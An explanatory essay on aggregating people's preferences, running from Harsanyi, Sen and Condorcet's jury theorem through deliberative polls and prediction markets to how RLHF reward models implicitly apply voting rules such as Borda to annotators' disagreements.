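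Someone who cares about equality will think soup is better, because both of them get something. She has to reject a premise, most naturally the third. The economist Peter Diamond argued against the second premise in 1967. He thought tossing a coin could be better than simply serving pasta, because the toss gives Carl a fair chance.

Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected to the third premise for another reason, that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. Suppose the cook proposes to serve pasta if it rains and curry if it doesn't. Ann is sure it will rain, and Carl is sure it won't. Each expects a dish they like better than soup, so both prefer this plan to soup. But one of them is wrong about the weather and won't get the dish they expect, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the plan is better.

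### Are those numbers a measure of well-being?

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. John Weymark later developed the objection. Ann's 0.7 for soup describes how she chooses among lotteries, and those choices may partly reflect a dislike of risk. In terms of well-being, soup might be only 49% of the way from curry to pasta.

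Suppose everyone is like this, with utility equal to the square root of well-being. One plan gives Ann a well-being of 1 and Carl 0. Another gives each of them 0.49. The unequal plan has slightly more total well-being, 1 against 0.98, but the utilities add up to 1 under the unequal plan and 1.4 under the equal one. If Harsanyi's sum gives the two people equal weight, it favours the equal plan, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being favours the unequal one.

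Harsanyi replied that Sen's distinction had no practical point. He argued that if the numbers from lotteries represent a person's interests whenever we choose a policy, we gain nothing by refusing to call them her welfare. This doesn't answer Sen's objection, because Sen doubted that these were the right numbers to call welfare.

Greaves offers Harsanyi a better defence, arguing that words such as "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. People could say that one meal was better for Ann than another, but nothing settled whether soup was 49% or 70% of the way from curry to pasta in how good it was for her. Harsanyi then gave the word a more exact meaning and showed what followed. On this view, the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", and he did not confuse two quantities.

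The defence depends on how much people can say about the size of benefits without thinking about lotteries. Most would agree that Ann gains far more from the end of a migraine than from a slightly better lunch. They would struggle to say whether she gains 50 times as much or 70, which fits Greaves's view that the ordinary notion of a benefit's size is vague. But if the ordinary notion excludes some scales, a scale based on Ann's attitude to risk could be one of them.

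Greaves accepts a different objection, which matters more to the canteen cook. Harsanyi's theorem lets us choose a unit for each person, and those units determine how much each person counts. If the cook gives each of the 40 pasta-lovers a range eight times as large as a curry-lover's, pasta wins. If she gives everyone the same range, curry wins. Both results are consistent with the theorem's premises. The theorem gives a reason to add people's tastes, but it does not answer Robbins because it doesn't settle how to compare one person's tastes with another's.

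Some philosophers have tried to get comparisons between people from Harsanyi's theorem itself. Nebel describes John Broome's proposal that when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also judging that it is greater. On this view, a cook who thinks Ann's aversion to coriander should outweigh Carl's mild enjoyment of it has already compared the two. This makes sense of the comparisons people are willing to make, but it can't help a cook who is undecided about whose benefit should count for more. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considered a related proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse. He conceded that it drew on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but did not think it rescued Harsanyi's conclusion.

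In another argument, Harsanyi asked what an observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being any member of the society. In the canteen, she would have a 60% chance of being a curry-lover and a 40% chance of being a pasta-lover. On the raw scores she could expect 4.0 from curry and 6.6 from pasta, so she would choose pasta. This is an appealing picture of impartiality, but she can calculate these averages only if she already knows how a curry-lover's lunch compares with a pasta-lover's. John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment, thought people in her situation should make the worst position as good as possible rather than maximise what they could expect on average.

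### Should every preference count?

A plain sum includes every preference, whatever it is for. Suppose ten of Ann's colleagues would each gain 1 unit from watching her eat coriander, and she would lose 8 units. Judged by the total, it is better to serve it to her.

Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences like these. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it has no reason to serve wishes that come from sadism, envy or malice. The colleagues' enjoyment of their own lunch would still count. Robert Goodin called this filtering "laundering preferences". He argued that it can be a way of respecting people, because they often disown some of their wishes and would not want others to act on them. A colleague who enjoys Ann's discomfort may be ashamed of it and leave it out when he argues in public for putting coriander on the menu.

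Not everyone is ashamed, though, and somebody then has to decide which preferences to remove. Harsanyi's exclusion also affects his theorem, because if everyone in a group wants something for a malicious reason, the premise about unanimous preferences holds only for their laundered preferences.

The strength of a preference may be a bad guide to its importance, even when the preference isn't malicious. T. M. Scanlon argued this in 1975 with the case of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than he wants food, but that doesn't mean other people have as strong a duty to help him build it as to help him eat. Scanlon called the claim to food more urgent, and thought that we need a standard of urgency other than how much each person wants things. In the canteen, a diner with diabetes may not care much what she eats, while Carl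 is passionate about curry, but she still has a stronger claim to a meal she can safely eat than he has to curry.

A defender of adding up tastes could say that the diabetic diner would care a great deal if she thought about what might happen to her. That reply works for many needs, but not for the man with the monument, who may have thought hard about going hungry and still prefer to build it. If his request is less urgent than a request for food, it must be for some reason other than his preferences. Scanlon's point is about what people owe one another as well as what makes a life go well.

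Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, consider a compromise in which a thing matters only if somebody wants it, but its importance doesn't depend on how much they want it. They point out the awkward result that something could remain very valuable while the desire for it shrank almost to nothing, then suddenly become worthless when the desire disappeared. They also argue that some things may matter even if nobody wants them, since people under a brutal regime may not dare to want freedom.

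### When everyone agrees but rights conflict

Sen found in 1970 that respecting personal choices can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences, even when nobody tries to add utilities. In his example, there is one copy of a book that some people consider indecent. Mr A prefers that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Ms B enjoy it. Ms B would like to read it, but she would be even more pleased to see Mr A forced to.

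1. Whether Mr A reads the book or nobody does is his own business. He prefers nobody, so that is better than his reading it.
2. Whether Ms B reads the book or nobody does is her own business. She prefers to read it, so that is better than nobody reading it.
3. But both of them prefer Mr A's reading it to Ms B's reading it, so by unanimity his reading it is better than hers.

Together these judgments form a circle, a problem Sen called the impossibility of a Paretian liberal. A procedure that works for all possible preferences can't both follow every unanimous preference and give each person the final say over even one such private matter.

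Sen and Williams suggest that the trouble comes from the weight given to unanimity. Mr A's wish to control Ms B's reading may be stronger than his wish to avoid the book, but he has a right to decide only what he reads himself. If his interfering wish deserves little weight, it isn't a good reason to override her choice, even when they agree. James Mirrlees, an economist more sympathetic to utilitarianism, proposed ignoring some effects of this kind when Mr A could decide not to be unhappy about Ms B's reading. But people can't always choose what upsets them, just as Ann can't choose to like coriander.

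The paradox is less worrying in the canteen when each diner can have a different dish. If Carl wants Ann to eat curry and she wants pasta, the cook can ignore Carl's preference. But if everyone must eat the same dish, each diner's choice of lunch is also a choice for the other 99, so the cook can't let every diner decide.

### Can discussion prevent cycles?

Discussion could solve the cook's problem by bringing everyone to agree, but this is unlikely with 100 diners. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that much less agreement is enough. There is no cycle if the options can be arranged on a single line so that each person has a favourite and likes the options on either side less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

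With three dishes, this means that nobody puts the middle one last. The canteen's rankings fail this test whichever dish is in the middle, since 33 diners put curry last, 32 put pasta last and 35 put lentils last. Suppose that after talking about lunch, the diners come to think of the dishes as running from light to rich, with lentils first, then pasta, then curry. The 32 diners who like lentils best now put pasta second and curry last. Pasta then beats curry by 65 to 35 and still beats lentils by 68 to 32, so there is no longer a cycle, even though nobody has changed their favourite dish.

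In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether real discussion has this effect. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials, then spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked the options before and after. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity policy in Texas, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut.

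For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants and calculated the share it fitted. In the original canteen example, this share is 68%, because a line with pasta in the middle fits everyone except the 32 people who put pasta last. Across the 13 issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points.

| Public attention before the poll | Number of issues | Average change in share |
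|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14.1 points |
| Moderate | 3 | +11.6 points |
| High | 3 | −0.6 points |

The largest increase, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. The options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. On issues such as the monarchy, people had probably done much of their thinking before the weekend.

On average, the participants became slightly more divided about which option was best, so they had not simply come to agree. On the ten issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, they found a larger increase among people who knew more about the issue at the end, 14.7 points compared with 5.2. This suggests that learning contributed to the increase, and that people were not only copying the views of politicians they liked. But the better-informed participants may have differed in other ways, such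 as their interest in politics.

The results are weaker evidence that discussion removes actual cycles. On all 13 issues, one option already beat or tied with every other before the weekend, so there was no cycle among the top options to remove. In the researchers' simulations, cycles become less likely as more people's rankings fit a single line, so discussion should reduce the risk in other cases.

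It is also unclear how far the findings apply to lunch. People learning about electricity can discover that coal is cheap and dirty, that wind is cleaner and costs more, and that gas lies between them. These facts give people with opposite priorities a reason to put the options in the same order, from cheapest to cleanest. Diners may care about richness, price, coriander and what their grandmothers used to cook, and no fact about the dishes makes one of these the right thing to focus on. If the lentil-lovers still prefer curry to pasta because they like spices, they have not misunderstood anything, and the group's preferences still form a cycle.

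## When does a vote measure a fact rather than a taste?

When the cook asks the diners whether the fish has gone off, the right answer doesn't depend on what they want, so their votes are evidence about it. Condorcet worked out how good that evidence can be in the same 1785 book where he described majority cycles. His result is now called the jury theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that they are right or wrong independently of one another. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

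Suppose each diner is right about fish 60% of the time. If the cook asks three of them, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) gives the figures for larger groups in the first two rows below, and the third row follows from the second.

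| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 right | Majority of 101 right | Majority of 1,001 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 60% | 75.3% | 97.9% | Almost 100% |
| 40% | 24.7% | 2.1% | Almost 0% |

If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, about 61 will vote correctly on average, and the majority is wrong only if chance lowers that number to 50 or fewer. So 101 mediocre judges of fish are more reliable than one expert who is right 90% of the time, although 11 of them would be less reliable.

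The third row shows what happens when voters are wrong more often than right. Spoiled tuna can make people ill without smelling bad, so diners who judge it by smell might be right only 40% of the time. The more of them the cook asks, the more likely she is to get the wrong answer.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that their errors can still be correlated because they have seen the same evidence or are distracted by the same noise and heat.

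Suppose the cook serves the fish plain on 80% of days, when each diner is right 70% of the time. On the other days she covers it in lemon, which hides the smell, and each diner is right only 20% of the time. Averaged over all days, each diner is still right 60% of the time. But a majority of 101 diners is almost always right on the plain days and almost always wrong on the lemon days, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. A million diners would do no better, because most of them would still be wrong on the lemon days.

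The cook would do better to consult people who have different evidence. One could smell the fish, another check the delivery date, and a third check the fridge temperature. If they discuss what they found before voting, each will know more, but they will be more likely to make the same mistake.

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, suggest using Condorcet's jury theorem backwards, to estimate from a result how reliable the voters were. If a large electorate votes 60 to 40 on a question of fact, and the theorem's assumptions hold, each voter had either about a 60% chance of being right or about a 40% chance. People can then ask which figure is more plausible for that subject, but sometimes neither is. In 1964, the US Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam, with only two votes against. It is hard to believe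 that senators were almost always right, or almost always wrong, on such matters. Goodin and Estlund conclude that the senators had all relied on the same source, President Johnson's false account of events.

### What a 60–40 split over lunch means

Suppose 100 diners vote 60 to 40 for curry over pasta. If curry is better only for the people who like it, the diners have no correct answer to find, and the result means that 60 people prefer curry and 40 prefer pasta. If one dish were better regardless of taste, the split would suggest that each diner had about a 60% chance of picking the better dish if it was curry, or about a 40% chance if it was pasta.

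Adding voters therefore affects the two kinds of vote differently. If diners are usually right about whether fish has gone off, a vote of 600 to 400 that it has is much stronger evidence than a vote of 60 to 40. A vote of 600 to 400 for curry is no better evidence than 60 to 40 that curry is the better dish, but it can be better evidence of what a larger population likes. If the 100 diners are a random sample of the 10,000 people who work nearby, the share of them who prefer curry is probably between 50% and 70%. A sample of 1,000 with the same split would narrow that range to 57% to 63%.

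A gastronomic realist, who thinks some dishes are better whatever anyone believes, could still apply the jury theorem to a vote on lunch, but he would need a reason to think that diners choose the better dish more often than the worse one. The cook can check diners' past votes on fish against laboratory tests, but it is hard to see what he could check their votes on curry against except more people's opinions.

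### Forecasts and weightings

The health programme that would prevent 20 child deaths a year and cost each household £30 raises both kinds of question. The answer to "Will this policy reduce child mortality?" is a forecast. Mortality figures may later show that it was wrong, although somebody also has to estimate how many children would have died without the programme. Deciding how much tax that reduction is worth means weighing the deaths prevented against the money, and no mortality figure can settle that.

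Whether a vote on the weighting resembles the vote on fish or the vote on curry depends on whether value is objective. If the right weighting depends on what citizens care about, the vote counts how many of them favour each answer. If a realist such as Enoch is right, one weighting may be correct, and voters may be good or bad at finding it. But the jury theorem can also apply without realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters could be right or wrong about what a moral standard requires even if their society constructed it, as long as it existed before the vote. For example, citizens who had already agreed to treat all children's lives as equally important could be wrong about which budget does that.

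A yes-or-no vote on the programme combines the two questions. One person may vote against it because she expects it to fail, and another because he expects it to succeed but thinks £30 is too much. Evidence from a trial might change her vote but would give him no reason to change his.

### The epistemic defence of democracy

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted citizens to treat voting as a search for the right answer. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that when an assembly votes on a law, the question is whether the law agrees with the general will, roughly what citizens want for their common good. In his view, someone who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken about the general will. Condorcet's theorem, published in 1785, gives a reason to believe that the losing side is likely to be wrong, but only if the theorem's assumptions hold.

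Joshua Cohen set out a modern version in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986). It has three parts:

- There is a standard of correct decisions that does not depend on the result of the vote.
- A vote expresses a belief about which policy meets that standard, rather than a preference for the policy.
- People adjust their beliefs in response to what others believe, since those beliefs are evidence about the correct answer.

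On the procedural view, no such standard exists, and a decision is right because people reached it in a fair way. Both sides can support majority rule when there are two options. With more options, they might favor different voting rules, and the original jury theorem no longer applies. List and Goodin extended the theorem to elections with any number of options in which the one with the most votes wins. Their version requires only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct one of three policies, and a 35% and a 25% chance of choosing the others, the correct policy comes first 69% of the time with 101 voters and 96.5% with 1,001. List and Goodin also found that the common voting rules are about equally good at finding the correct option once there are more than about 50 voters, so people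 can choose among those rules on grounds of fairness without losing much accuracy.

These calculations support the case for democracy only if voters are more likely than chance to answer the question correctly. Surveys show that most voters know little about public affairs, but ignorance alone would make them no less accurate than a coin flip. Goodin and Estlund observe that voters are more likely to do worse than chance when they all rely on the same misleading source.

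The theorem can also support rule by experts, which is a more awkward problem for epistemic democrats. Eleven experts who were each right 80% of the time would reach the correct majority decision about 99% of the time, slightly more often than the 101 diners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Estlund replies that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the experts are, so the people they ruled could reasonably object. This reply is convincing for politics as a whole, where a test of competence would itself be disputed, but weaker for narrow forecasts, where people have track records.

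### When voters answer different questions

Cohen's account works only if voters express beliefs about the common good, but some people vote for whatever suits them. Jonathan Wolff described the problem in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). If everyone votes for their own interest, the result at least shows what would benefit the majority, and if everyone votes for the common good, it shows what the majority believes about the common good. But if some voters do one and some do the other, the result may not show either of these things.

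For example, suppose the canteen proposes to open an hour earlier and raise the price of lunch to pay for it.

| Diners | Would it benefit them? | Do they think it is best for everyone? | What they vote on | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Yes | No | Their own interest | Yes |
| 20 | No | Yes | The common good | Yes |
| 45 | No | No | Either | No |

The proposal wins by 55 votes to 45. But it would leave 65 diners worse off, and 80 think it is a bad idea overall. The count is correct, and nobody voted against their own goal.

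Organizers could address this by telling voters which question to answer, but in real elections they rarely do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a presidential election, voters could be deciding who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Even a clearly worded ballot can't control people's motives, and a diner who expects everyone else to vote selfishly may feel foolish voting to raise the price of her own lunch.

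### When splitting the question changes the answer

Another remedy is to vote on the forecast and the weighting separately. This can produce a different decision from a direct vote, even when every voter is consistent. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are on a committee deciding whether a canteen should cut the salt in its soup. They agree that it should if the present amount is harming diners and preventing that harm is worth a blander soup, and that otherwise it should not.

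| | The salt is harming diners | Preventing that harm is worth a blander soup | Cut the salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept each of two premises while a majority rejects the conclusion, even though everyone agrees that the conclusion follows from the two together. Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Pettit proved a result, similar to Arrow's theorem, showing that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, treats all members alike, and settles each statement only by what members think of that statement, using the same rule for every statement.

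If the committee votes only on the premises and accepts what follows, it cuts the salt. It can then give the diners its reasons, but two of its three members oppose the decision. If it votes only on the conclusion, it leaves the salt alone but can't explain why without contradicting the majority view on one of the premises. A chairman who knows everyone's views can get either result by choosing the procedure.

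Voting on the premises has an advantage when one of them is a factual claim, because the committee can hand that question to people who know more about it, such as a doctor with the diners' blood-pressure readings, and keep the decision about blandness for itself.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposed dividing the work of a whole government in this way. Citizens would elect representatives, who would define a numerical measure of national welfare, which might combine income with things such as health, leisure and the state of the environment. Speculators would then bet on which policies would raise that measure, and a policy would become law when the betting clearly favoured it.

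To test the health programme, the government would open two markets in a ticket that pays £1 for every point the country scores on the measure in ten years' time. It would cancel all trades in the first market if it rejected the programme, and all trades in the second if it adopted the programme. If tickets cost £62 in the first market and £60 in the second, traders seem to expect the programme to add two points, so the government would adopt it.

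Hanson defends markets by arguing that traders lose money when they are wrong, so people who know little have a reason to stay out and people who know more have a reason to bet heavily. A voter who makes a bad forecast faces almost no consequences, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. But market prices could still be misleading. If governments tend to start health programmes when the economy is doing well, tickets in the first market may cost more for that reason, even if the programme does nothing.

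More fundamentally, the measure of success already contains the disputed values. Suppose the country has a million households, so the programme costs £30 million a year, or £1.5 million for each death it prevents. The programme lowers the score if the measure treats a child's death as equal to £1 million of lost household spending, and raises it if the figure is £2 million. Traders who agree about every consequence of the programme would therefore support it under one measure and oppose it under the other.

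Hanson can reply that this is why citizens vote on values, and that arguing openly about the £2 million is better than leaving it buried in a vote on the whole programme. This is fair if people know their values well enough to state them in advance. But the measure would need a weight for every important thing a policy could affect, and anything left out would count for nothing. The experiments on prices and social security numbers suggest that people often have no settled figure until somebody asks. People also learn what they value by considering particular cases. If the policy that scored best on the measure closed every rural hospital, many citizens would conclude that the measure was wrong, and would want to reject the policy before working out how to correct the formula.

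The proposal is more promising when people already agree on a narrow goal. If a government has set aside £30 million to prevent child deaths and must choose between vaccines and cleaner water, a market could help it compare the two options without first deciding what a life is worth.

### Can other people predict what someone will enjoy?

A forecast can also be about a taste. Whether Ann will enjoy a film she hasn't seen depends on her own tastes, but she can predict wrongly and find out by watching it. Other people's reactions may therefore be evidence about hers, even if none of them is right or wrong about the film.

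*The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) found in two laboratory studies that simple averages of other participants' judgments were useful for predicting what a given person would enjoy. According to IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, 108 people in the first study rated music from many genres. In the second, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the complete films, and watched them a week later. The researchers think as few as 10 to 15 opinions can be enough if the group has a good mix of tastes.

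Averaging helps because people's differences from Ann partly cancel out. Suppose she would rate a film 50 out of 100, and three friends rate it 30, 60 and 90. Their ratings miss hers by 20, 10 and 40 points, but their average of 60 misses by only 10. If all three love musicals and she doesn't, they might rate a musical 80, 85 and 90, and averaging would not correct the error they share. In the model proposed by Müller-Trede and colleagues, the benefit therefore depends on how diverse the crowd is, how similar its tastes are to the person's own, and how clearly people can tell what they like. Someone who knows little about a kind of music can gain from almost anyone's opinion, while someone who knows it well gains more from people with similar tastes.

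One person can get some of this benefit alone. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, asked people how much they liked various paintings and pieces of music, and how much they thought the average person would. The average of a person's two answers predicted other people's ratings better than the first answer alone, mainly because it was less extreme. A cook who loves her new curry could use the same method to help decide how much to make.

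Whether Ann should follow everyone or only people like her depends on how much she knows about their tastes. In *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2015) used 14,000 people's ratings of the same 100 jokes. They divided these people into groups of 250 and used the ratings of others in the group to try to predict which of two jokes each person would find funnier. The table gives the results when they had the most data on whose tastes were similar.

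| Whose ratings they used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 54% |
| The one person with the most similar ratings | 59% |
| Everyone else in the group | 62% |
| The ten people with the most similar ratings | 64% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a random person's sense of humour helps very little. Judging by the joke's length alone was right 57% of the time. Even the most similar person was a worse guide than the whole group, partly because some apparent matches are luck.

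Luck matters more when people have little experience in common. In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (2017), a larger analysis of the same data, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog found that the ten most similar people predicted a person's choices better than the whole group did only after about 15 shared jokes. The whole group predicted more than 70% of choices for people with the most mainstream tastes. For people whose tastes ran against the majority's, it did worse than chance, much as a large jury does when its members are usually wrong. Ann's tastes run against the majority's whenever a popular dish contains coriander.

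At least for wine, critics' ratings can be a better guide to what an amateur will like than other amateurs' ratings. In *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) collected 25,907 ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux wines (counting each vintage separately) from 14 professional critics or publications and 120 amateurs on the website Vivino. On average, critics' ratings correlated at 0.60 with one another and 0.36 with amateurs' ratings, while amateurs' ratings correlated at only 0.27 with one another. When the researchers predicted which of two wines an amateur would rate higher, using critics' ratings rather than other amateurs' raised the success rate by more than three percentage points. Using both was slightly better still, provided they used ratings from at least five people.

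The critics in this study agree much more than the competition judges who gave the same wine both bronze and gold. But the judges tasted blind, while the critics knew which wines they were rating, so a château's reputation may have influenced the critics' ratings. If it also influenced the amateurs' ratings, the critics could predict those ratings well without being especially good at judging the wine itself.

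Critics had also rated 53% of the wines on average, compared with 5% for amateurs, which made it easier to tell whose tastes the critics matched. An earlier study of films, which Analytis and colleagues discuss, found that a large database of amateurs was slightly more useful than a selection of critics. This may be because almost anyone can watch and rate hundreds of films, while few people can afford to open hundreds of bottles of Bordeaux.

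## What does an AI system learn from people's preferences?

Companies that build chatbots use people's choices to predict which answers users will like, much as critics' ratings can help predict which wine an amateur will like. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a passage. A likely continuation can still be a poor answer, so developers train the model further on people's judgments of what it writes.

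The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to cook lentils.

1. The chatbot writes two answers, A and B. An annotator, someone paid or asked to judge an AI system's outputs, says which is better. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, on all sorts of questions.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, or reward. They adjust it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to get the higher scores.
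3. They train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it answered before.

The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no annotator has read. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

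Here d is A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as d grows. The probability depends only on d, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

Suppose A is a brief recipe, B is a recipe that explains every step, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer A. The formula fits this split when e^d equals 60/40, so the reward gap d is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

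How much that gap affects the chatbot depends on how hard the developers push it towards high rewards in the third step. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call this the tilt strength. In the ideal case, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(tilt strength × reward), then rescales the chances so they add up to 100%. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A or B, the results are as follows.

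| Tilt strength | Odds of A against B after training | How often the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At a tilt strength of 1, the chatbot gives the brief recipe as often as annotators preferred it. At 10, the 40% of people who wanted every step explained hardly ever get that.

### Mistakes and tastes look the same

Whether 98% is a good result depends on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose the two answers differ on a matter of fact, such as whether red lentils need soaking overnight (they don't), and each annotator has a 60% chance of being right. About 60 of 100 will then prefer the correct answer. The reward gap is again 0.41, and strong training produces a chatbot that is right 98% of the time. Pooling many weak judgments improves accuracy here for the same reason as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If the answers differ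 only in length, neither preference is mistaken, and the same training makes the chatbot give the length the majority prefers almost every time.

The reward model receives only the question and the answers, so it can't distinguish a momentary slip from a lasting taste. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. This includes slips, tastes and the instructions given to the annotator. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and others about which was less harmful, and a model fitted to all of them together has no input showing which kind each comparison is.

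One way to separate error from taste is to ask annotators the same question again a few weeks later. If they are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they will repeat their answers only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they have stable tastes, they will repeat their answers nearly 100% of the time.

Agreement close to 52% would be good evidence that the split was mostly noise. Agreement close to 100% is harder to interpret, because people can also repeat the same mistake. An annotator whose mother always soaked red lentils may choose the wrong answer every time. The developers would need another test, such as showing annotators a reliable cookbook and seeing who changes their mind.

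Developers often can't run even the first test, because many datasets contain only one annotator's choice for each question. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison from each person, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50–50 result. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell them apart.

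### The voting rule inside a reward model

When tastes really differ, fitting a single set of rewards amounts to holding an election. Suppose there are three answers, and 60 annotators rank them A, B, C while 40 rank them B, C, A. A would beat either B or C in a majority vote, by 60 to 40, but a reward model that can give each answer any score will rank B first.

It does so because the fitted rewards follow the Borda rule. In the version used here, an answer's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. A scores 0.6, because 60% prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. B scores 0.7, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. C scores 0.2. The best-fitting reward for B is about 0.31 higher than A's, and the one for C is about 1.24 lower than A's.

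| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | What the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The rewards rank A and B in the opposite order to their head-to-head result. No set of three scores can match all three results, and this set comes closest overall.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the link with the Borda rule for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics back to the logician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof, which runs roughly as follows:

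1. Take any answer and average its predicted chances of beating the others. If this average is lower than the answer's actual average, raising its reward improves the fit. If it is higher, lowering the reward does.
2. At the best fit, neither change helps, so the predicted average equals the actual average, which is the Borda score. In the table, A's predicted 42% and 78% average 60%.
3. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it also has a higher predicted average.
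4. Ranking the answers by reward is therefore the same as ranking them by Borda score.

B may not be a bad choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. The Borda rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. Which answer would do more good depends on how strongly people feel, and the comparisons don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Training on their choices improves the answers slightly for most users and makes them much worse for the students who need the grant. (A developer who wanted to correct for this would have to compare gains and losses between people, which Robbins doubted that science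 could justify.)

The result also depends on C, although hardly anyone wants it. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The Borda rule violates Arrow's independence condition, and this is a bigger problem with chatbots because they can write the same answer in many slightly different ways. B comes first if versions of C make up more than a fifth of the answers that annotators compare, and A comes first if they make up less. The mix of answers a chatbot produces before training can therefore determine which answer it favours afterwards.

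Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 60 people who like A best falsely ranked B last, B's score would fall to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6.

Actual training departs from this ideal case in several ways. For example, developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The ranking then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which orders answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the winner changes to A.

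A real reward model also can't set each answer's score independently, because it calculates every score from the same internal numbers. This lets it score new answers, but improving its fit to one comparison may worsen its fit to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

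### What annotators disagree about

These calculations matter most if annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Not counting pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

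The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
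| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, people also disagreed about refusals. One prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said there were none.

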